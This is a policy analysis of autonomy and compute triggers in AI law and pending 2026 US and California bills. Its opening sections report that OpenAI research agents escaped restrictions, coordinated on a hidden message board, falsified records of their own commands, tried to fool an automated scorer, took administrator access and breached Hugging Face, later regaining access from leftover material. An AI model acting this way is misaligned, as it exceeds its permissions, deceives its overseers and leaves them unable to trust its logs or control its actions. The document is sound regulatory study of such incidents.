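The table shows whether the research model met each of five triggers as of early July. The answers are inferences, partly because OpenAI says only that the model is comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Trigger | Would it have applied before July? | Would the duty have covered internal testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Probably | Yes, in part, under California's SB 53 |
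| Time horizon above eight hours | Probably, if anyone had measured it | Only if the law required a test before internal use |
| Replication test | Probably if one component was enough; otherwise unclear | Only if the law required a test before internal use |
| Limit of 100 unsupervised actions | Yes, for every agent | Only if the limit applied outside deployment |
| Incident | Yes, if escaping a restriction counted | Yes, if the law covered incidents during testing |

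SB 53 had been in force since January, and its rules on internal use would have covered the research model if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is less clear that the EU AI Act covered the model, because the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. The Commission also could not enforce those duties until August.

A compute trigger therefore probably applied before the break-in but did not prevent it. SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards, and it might not have required OpenAI to report the incident, since no one appears to have been hurt. The incident fits the law's deception category better, because many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, so OpenAI could dispute that this category applied.

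GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025. At the pace METR measured, a leading model would have reached about 21 hours by early July 2026. An eight-hour threshold would therefore probably have covered both GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size. However, a law that required testing only before public release would not have covered the research model.

The break-in also happened during a capability test, and a time horizon trigger requires such tests. If strict containment becomes mandatory only after a model gets a high score, the first test can take place without it. A law could avoid this by basing the security requirements for the first test on training compute or on the score of the developer's previous model.

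Leading models had already done fairly well in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of obtaining resources, so a rule triggered by success at any one component of replication would probably have covered the research model. During the incident, agents took over computing resources that another company's customer was renting. But OpenAI's summary doesn't report any agent copying its own model to an outside computer, so a rule requiring success at every component might not have applied even after the attack.

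On 19 July, agents running a different research model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software. No model replicated, so a replication test that checks whether copies of a model keep running would not detect this persistent access.

A limit on consecutive unsupervised actions might have kept many agents off the message board, since OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use it. Even so, 1,200 agents limited to 100 actions each could take 120,000 actions between them and pass their work to one another. Osogami's proposal would count connected actions together, but OpenAI did not realise how extensively the agents were cooperating.

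The count would also need protection from the agents, because it could be wrong if it relied on records they had falsified. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the examples they saw were small-scale.

**Incidents.** A duty that began with an incident had several chances to apply before the attack. OpenAI reports these warning signs:

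- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using OpenAI's internal software as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of that software. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

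A law requiring developers to stop and investigate whenever an agent escapes a restriction could have applied more than six weeks before the attack. If the duty began only when an agent seriously damaged another company, it would not have applied until the attack was under way. In practice it would have applied even later, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not understand the significance of the message board, although an internal team had seen similar activity in May. An incident-based law would therefore need to define when a company has discovered an incident and which staff must be told. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The law would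 need to restrict the agents during any investigation.

### Testing one agent or many

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. An agent working alone would gain nothing from doing this. The researchers could not tell how much the coordination helped overall, and by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

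Using more agents also makes a rare success more likely. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a particular security flaw. If testers run it ten times, the chance that at least one run succeeds is about 10%. With 700 independent attempts, the chance is 99.9% (1 − 0.99^700), and a shared message board lets every other agent use the discovery. Copies of the same model often fail in the same way, so the real chance would be lower, but a test of one agent could still greatly understate what the group can do.

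A legal test could run as many copies of a model as its developer normally does and let them communicate. This would be expensive, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI just to investigate what had happened.

The software and instructions around a model also affect its behavior. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. A law based only on measurements of the model itself would not account for this difference.

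### Where a model ends and a system begins

Some laws give different duties to the developer of a model and the company that builds a system with it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent boundary between models and systems. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them, and that a system contains one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.

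An AI agent is a system by this definition because it combines a model with components such as tools and memory. The group that attacked Hugging Face is harder to classify. It could count as one system with many copies of two models, but the agents connected themselves to each other. Responsibility was still fairly easy to assign because OpenAI ran all the agents. If agents from several companies had met on a public message board, no single company would have controlled the whole group.

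The boundary also matters when someone changes a model after its developer has tested it. Suppose a developer releases a model for download with a measured time horizon of six hours, below a legal threshold of eight. One company adds a web browser and memory, and lets 500 copies share notes. Another trains the model further to make it more persistent. Both products might exceed eight hours, but the developer's test result would still be six.

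Sun and colleagues would say that the first company has built a new system around an unchanged model, while the second has changed the model itself, even if it stores the new parameters in a separate file called an adapter. Under the EU Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model and puts it on the market may become a provider with its own duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so an adapter that greatly increased autonomy with much less compute would not meet it.

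Sun and colleagues discuss an alternative proposal based on how much a model's behaviour has changed. This would suit an autonomy trigger better, but it would not cover the first company, which did not modify the model. They advise lawmakers to extend a law's scope explicitly instead of stretching the meaning of "model", and to assign each duty to an identifiable party.

The first company might have to test its finished system, since it chose the tools and the number of copies. The original developer might also have to test the model with the tools and further training that others are likely to add. The developer's testing is especially important for downloadable models, because many of their users will never run a safety test.

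### OpenAI's response and California's lawsuit

By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the research model family involved, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August.

OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation and internet controls, and now monitors models' written reasoning in more of its research. This monitoring is mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This is in effect a capability threshold that applies before release. When the monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI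 says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, while legislators were considering new AI bills. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

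California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had investigated openly, published independent findings, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

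The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which has a compute or capability threshold. The state can therefore challenge OpenAI's conduct without proving how much compute OpenAI used to train the research model or how the model scored on an autonomy test. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a court still has to decide whether the allegations are true and whether OpenAI broke the law.

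## Bills of 2026 in Congress and California

Several frontier AI bills were before Congress by early December 2026, and California lawmakers introduced more on 7 December. None is law. Any federal bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would mainly do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Make developers submit powerful models to federal testing | Sent to Senate committee, 29 September 2025 |
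| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | Require disclosure and audits; allow emergency orders | Sent to House committees, 23 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Make developers able to shut systems down | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders | Ban superintelligence and create a federal AI department | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Set up independent evaluations; let government block models | Published by 4 December 2026 |
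| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Put government evaluators inside companies; set safety standards | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Require approval before release | Announced 3 December 2026 |
| California package | State lawmakers | Pause self-improving AI; require shutdown plans | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules on safety frameworks closely matched those in the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) likewise starts with training compute, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It prints the threshold as "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section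 Summary* gives the intended figure, 10^26.

The bill then sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including their affiliates' revenue and spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
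| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The spending test partly closes a gap in the state laws, which impose their full duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion over three years would count as large under the federal bill. If it earned only $40 million, it would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent.

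The bill includes autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, but autonomy does not affect which models or developers the bill covers. The definition uses the same levels of death and damage as the state laws. The risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

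The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states' laws do, because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. So it might cover the earlier example of a coding agent that copies itself to a rented server, which California's law would not treat as a reportable loss of control. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer could argue that it never lost control of a copy it deleted within a day.

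Large developers would set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as they do under the state laws. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for the developers' frameworks. The Under Secretary might be able to use this power to make every large developer test for self-replication. The licensed organisations that assess the largest developers would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and could lose their licences if new technology made those methods obsolete.

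The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary determination, and it would last 45 days.

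An autonomy test could help to justify such an order, but a high score would rarely be enough. The Secretary would have to show a "present or impending" danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, and a laboratory test in which a model spreads across eight prepared machines shows only that it is able to spread under those conditions. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have the burden of justifying it.

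### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them or replace them with a capability test. The bill nevertheless directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, accounting for improvements in algorithms and hardware.

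These instructions could conflict if the Under Secretary, who must review the thresholds at least every two years, concluded that better algorithms had made some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations dangerous. Only Congress could then bring those models under the law.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold can only rise, which assures small developers that an official cannot suddenly impose new duties on them and keeps the law from covering a growing number of harmless models as large training runs become common. But this limit makes the Act less adaptable than the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission designate a smaller model, or SB 1047, which would have let a California agency change the compute figure.

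The bill would also stop states from filling this gap by barring them from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. In a July statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI nevertheless called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, partly because its override of state law was narrower than the June draft's.

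The bill had three sponsors from each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By December, Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

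Of the three, the revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models, whereas SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Testing before internal use would matter for a system like the research model in the July break-in, which OpenAI never intended to release.

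Hashim and colleagues don't mention a power in any of the three bills to designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. Their short comparison could have left one out, but such a power would be a major departure from the US laws passed so far. The blocking powers do depend on how dangerous a model is, so a measurement of autonomy could affect how the law treats a model it already covers.

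SAFE comes closest to regulating autonomy directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development. It could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

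CAISI would find a limit on inputs much easier to enforce than one on capability growth. Suppose it barred a company from more than doubling its best model's time horizon in a year, and the estimate rose from 10 hours to 22. METR's usual margin of error is too wide for CAISI to establish from those estimates that the true horizon had more than doubled, though testing both models on the same tasks would help. A limit on training compute would avoid this problem but miss growth from better algorithms.

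SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone harmed by an agent could make a claim without an autonomy score, because liability depends on what the agent did. A court might find it harder to determine what the developer intended, since people give agents broad goals and let them choose the steps.

Most of SAFE's measures would start after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's most recent results suggest, they would grow 32-fold over those 18 months, so regulators would need to update any autonomy threshold before it first applied.

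Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the SAFE draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes an earlier outline. In it, Jacobs cited models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text.

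### Superintelligence in the Hawley-Blumenthal and Sanders bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems and would fine developers that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that a compute threshold determines which developers have these duties.

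The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It works autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments while pursuing broad goals.
- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most fields or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that substantially escape human control.

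No existing test could determine whether a system meets this definition. METR's time horizon is relevant to the first item, but METR's tasks are not open-ended. To test the second, a regulator would have to choose a sample of human work and a standard of performance. The third requires only a potential ability, so a developer would struggle to prove that its model lacks it. Since a system must meet all three, the definition would exclude a model that was very good at copying itself but mediocre at most other work.

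The vagueness matters less here because the definition does not determine who has to submit models for testing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that the department would evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and recommend ways to oversee them, possibly including nationalisation. The department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent regulation within 360 days. According to Congress.wiki, the plan must analyse test results on self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development.

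The bill therefore uses compute to select models and leaves Congress to choose any capability thresholds after seeing the test results. The version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists this as one of its purposes, so that lawmakers regulate "on the basis of empirical testing". Setting thresholds this way would take longer, because Congress would still have to pass a second law.

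Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes further and would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under a ban, the definition of superintelligence would determine whether a system is legal, so a regulator or court would have to settle disputes that a testing programme could leave open. Before training a system, developers would also need to know whether it would be legal, even though they could not yet test it.

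In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Stanciuc (2026) reported the same month in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on their bill, Sanders's proposed ban or John Kennedy's Senate kill switch bill.

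### The House kill switch bill

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the power to issue these orders as one for certain emergencies.

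An inspector could check the first duty without measuring a model's autonomy, by having the developer stop every copy in a drill and timing how long it took. The drill would have to include research and internal systems, because a switch cannot reliably stop copies that the company has lost track of. After the July break-in, OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model when it first shut down that model family.

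A shutdown order would require a judgement about what the system can do. Existing tests could supply evidence about hacking or replication, but none directly measures the chance of catastrophic harm. A shutdown switch would be least useful against a system that had already copied itself to computers its developer did not control, so testing for replication would help show how much protection the switch could offer.

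### Self-improvement as a trigger

Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a ban on self-improving AI, and the California package of 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on such AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package is also meant to strengthen human oversight, set safety standards and ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

"Self-improving" could describe anything from an engineer using a coding agent to fix one line of training software to a group of agents choosing experiments, running them and training a successor without supervision. A moratorium on any use of AI to improve AI would stop ordinary work at the leading companies. If it covered only fully automated research, companies could avoid it by having a person approve each new training run.

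Lawmakers could define the restricted activity by how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's policy does this, but the estimate of the normal pace was too uncertain to show whether its July models had crossed the threshold. A company facing a legal ban would have a strong reason to choose the estimate that kept it below the limit.

A rule about human oversight would be easier to check. For example, it could forbid agents from starting a training run above a certain size unless a named employee had reviewed the plan. An auditor could compare approvals with computing records. Because the rule limits what agents may do, it would work without a test of the model's ability. However, an employee who approved every plan without reading it would defeat the rule's purpose.

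One of the California bills would instead cap the compute used to build more capable systems. Companies can count operations, but they would need rules for separating this work from serving customers, since the same chips and agents can do both. A fixed cap would also limit self-improvement less over time if AI researchers kept making each operation more productive. If they found ways to get three times as much from each operation every year, the effective compute allowed under the cap would triple each year. The cap would still slow research that needs large experiments, and it would give auditors something more definite to measure than the pace of discovery.

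The Assure Act, another California proposal, would place independent auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*; PYMNTS, 2026, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026). Auditors who saw research records throughout the year could assess automation much better than those who read only a finished report.

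A disclosure duty could start with a looser definition than a moratorium. If the definition were too broad, a disclosure duty would make companies file some unnecessary information, while a moratorium could halt a company's research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models.

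### Laws that depend on tests nobody has agreed

In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a marked-up copy of OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint relies on "measurement and definitions that do not exist", including for self-improvement and loss of control. The institute expects it to take several years to build the evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors to apply them.

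OpenAI's blueprint would leave CAISI to develop the methods later. This is reasonable for duties to report or cooperate with tests, because those duties would help CAISI collect the data it needs. It is much less satisfactory for bans and release decisions, because companies could not know what the law required until CAISI finished.

Some supporters of independent verification want private groups to do it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing such groups because the tests do not exist. It says small organisations such as METR and Apollo Research now depend on whatever access they can negotiate, while a licensed market would attract money and staff. Such a market could produce better tests sooner, but it could also reward the assessors that AI companies find easiest to satisfy. The July FRONTIER Act therefore requires assessors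 to show that they are independent of the AI industry.

The Institute for Security and Technology is most concerned about the order in which provisions take effect. A federal law can displace state rules immediately, while tests and assessors take years to develop, leaving a period when neither system works. This objection applies to the July FRONTIER Act, which would override parts of the state laws, but much less to the three December proposals, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

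### Anthropic's draft and the companies' positions

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it from a confidential copy that Politico obtained. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

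Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess companies and their frontier models. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt". That criticism is compatible with supporting a narrower override.

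An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it contained policies the company had advocated since June. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called in early December for national standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues.

Anthropic's draft would let the government intervene partly on the basis of a model's autonomy, but only when the danger is very high. The agents in the July break-in evaded OpenAI's controls, but no one appears to have been hurt. To block the model under the draft, the government would have had to show that another escape was imminent and could cause harm on a far larger scale.

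## How the cases compare and what a workable trigger must specify

The frontier AI laws passed so far all start from training compute. Tests and proposals that address autonomy itself use many different triggers, which the table compares with those in the laws. No law yet uses time horizons, replication tests, action limits or autonomy certificates, so those rows describe how each would work as a trigger.

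| Case | Trigger | Who measures | When | Covers | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle levels | Role the maker gives the user | Manufacturer | Before sale | A driving feature | A level 2 feature stays at level 2 however well it drives |
| EU AI Act, presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Before or during training | A general-purpose model | Developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk |
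| EU AI Act, designation | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models | European Commission | Usually after training | A general-purpose model | No cut-off; the Commission decides each case |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the full duties | Developer | Before or during training | A model and its developer | No official can add a model below the threshold |
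| SB 1047, April 2024 text | More than 10^26 operations, or equivalent expected performance | Developer | Before training | A model | Developer compares its model with a hypothetical one |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending for further duties | Developer | Before or during training | A model and its developer | Officials can raise the threshold but not lower it |
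| Company safety frameworks | A capability or pace of research that the company chooses | The company | Before release and in regular reports | A model or the company's research | The company decides and can revise the threshold |
| Time horizon | Task length, such as eight hours | An evaluator such as METR | After training | A model with a scaffold | Depends on which end of the confidence interval counts |
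| Replication tests | Self-copying, or one step towards it | Government or outside testers | After training | A model with a scaffold | Depends on how the law treats partial success |
| Osogami's action limit | Number of actions without a human | Developer, from logs | During use | An agent or linked agents | The agent stops until a human intervenes |
| Autonomy certificates | How little the agent involves its user | A certifier | Before use | A model, its tools and its setting | New tools require a new certificate |
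| Incidents, such as the July break-in | Something a system has done | Usually the developer's staff | After the event | The system involved | Staff judge whether the event counts |

Lawmakers prefer compute in large part because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. In most of these cases, the organisation that would have the duty also measures whether it has met the trigger. This is riskier for a capability threshold than for a compute threshold, because compute is easier to audit. EU designation, certificates and outside tests avoid this problem, but they need an independent body with enough staff and access to the models.

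Vehicle levels, certificates and action limits mainly concern how a system may operate, so they suit duties about supervision. Capability thresholds suit duties about security, because someone who steals a model can ignore the permissions its developer set.

### Using compute to choose which models to test

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes two ways of combining compute with capability tests. A law can require tests only for models above a compute threshold. Or it can also cover models below the threshold if they are capable enough, as the EU does with designation. Heim and Koessler favour the first approach.

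To compare the designs, suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 10 of them are above a legal autonomy threshold. An autonomy test correctly classifies 90% of the models above the threshold and 90% of those below it. A compute threshold would select 30 models, including 9 of the 10 that are above the autonomy threshold.

| Design | Models tested | Correctly covered | Missed | Wrongly covered |
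|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 200 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Compute selects, then the test decides | 30 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Compute alone | 0 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| Either compute or a positive test is enough | 170 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 37.9 |

If the regulator tests every model, about two thirds of the positive results are wrong, even though the test is 90% accurate, because it wrongly flags 19 of the 190 models below the threshold. If the regulator first uses training compute to select which models to test, only 21 of those 190 are tested, and about one in five positive results is wrong. However, selecting by compute also misses about one more model above the threshold.

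The two-stage design also needs far less testing. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks each, so testing 200 models would take at least 200 to 400 weeks, compared with 30 to 60 weeks for 30 models. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the regulator could get nearly the same accuracy by testing all 200 models and then retesting the 28 that tested positive, but that would take 228 tests instead of 30. The errors may well not be independent, since a weak scaffold would understate the same model's ability both times.

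A developer whose model is wrongly covered pays for unnecessary audits and may have to delay its product, so it has good reason to contest the result. If the test misses a model it should cover, the public bears the risk without knowing about it, and the developer has no reason to complain. Regulators will therefore hear much more about wrongly covered models than about missed ones, and may come under pressure to make the test too lenient.

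Lawmakers can change the pass mark to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. Suppose that with a lower pass mark, the test caught 95% of models above the autonomy threshold but wrongly flagged 20% of those below it. Among the 30 selected models, it would miss about 0.5 instead of 0.9 and wrongly flag about 4 instead of 2. That might be acceptable for a duty to report or improve security, but not for a ban on release. The tenth model would be missed at any pass mark, because the compute threshold keeps it from being tested.

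### When smaller models catch up

The compute stage becomes less useful as smaller models improve. Suppose that a few years later 40 of the 200 models are above the same autonomy threshold, but only 25 of them are among the 30 that compute selects. The two-stage design would find 22.5 and miss 17.5, while testing every model would miss only 4. The test is as accurate as before, and almost all the extra misses come from the 15 capable models that nobody tests.

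One remedy is to set the compute threshold well below the level at which the dangerous capability usually appears. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that changes made after training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. If a capability usually appeared at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a regulator allowing for the thirtyfold case would start testing at 10^25 FLOP. The article also suggests lower thresholds for some duties on downloadable models, because other people can train them further and the developer cannot recall them.

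A law could also set a lower threshold for a particular class of models. The revoked US executive order set the threshold at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Lawmakers could do the same for models trained to act as agents, but they would have to say how much agent training puts a model in that class. The article notes that it is similarly difficult to verify how much biological data a developer used.

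Random testing would show whether the compute threshold was missing capable models. In the later example, if the regulator tested 10 of the 170 unselected models, the sample would have about a 61% chance of including at least one of the 15 capable ones. The test would also wrongly flag about one model in the sample, so the regulator should retest any flagged model before changing the threshold.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose using capability tests in much this way. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs, and argue that capability tests cannot be the main trigger because such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. But they would let regulators adjust the compute threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. They leave open which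 tests to use and call for a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

### Knowing the rules before training

Companies need to know their legal duties before they commit money. EU courts call this principle legal certainty. It requires rules to be clear and precise, but they can leave some doubt about their meaning, as A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains.

Under a two-stage law, a company planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would know in advance that it had to arrange a test, but not which duties would follow. It could make a reasonable guess if the regulator had published the test method and threshold. Suppose the threshold is an eight-hour time horizon and the company's last model scored five hours. The company can budget for the duties if it expects its next model to score about 20 hours, but if it expects nine, the estimate is too close to the threshold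 for it to be sure.

The regulator can keep the test tasks secret without making the law unclear if it publishes sample tasks and explains the scoring. Changing the pass mark after a company has started training is a more serious problem, because the company may already have bought chips and planned its security around the old rule.

EU law on large online platforms has already led to court cases about uncertain measurements. The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. A trigger based on user numbers already covers a leading AI service, though it doesn't measure autonomy.

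### Zalando's user count

The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. The Commission designated it a very large platform in April 2023, based on more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando replied that only about 30 million counted, because the DSA's platform rules apply to content from other sellers. It estimated that figure from the value of those sellers' sales.

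The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected Zalando's challenge in September 2025. A visitor can see another seller's product without buying it, so the value of sales was the wrong measure. Zalando could not tell which people had seen such products. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million people as having seen them.

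Under the ruling, a company that keeps poor records bears the consequences. An AI law could similarly presume that a model is above the threshold if its developer hasn't tested it properly. However, lawmakers should not require proof that the model lacks the ability. A shop can in principle record which pages its visitors saw, but even if a model fails to copy itself in a long series of tests, those failures cannot prove that it is unable to.

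Zalando also argued that the law was too uncertain because the Commission had never adopted an official counting method. The court disagreed and held that each company was responsible for choosing a reliable method that did not undercount its users. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* reports that many companies counted only people who stayed for a minimum time, which ranged from 3 to 45 seconds. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal and that the lack of a common method meant the law was applied unevenly.

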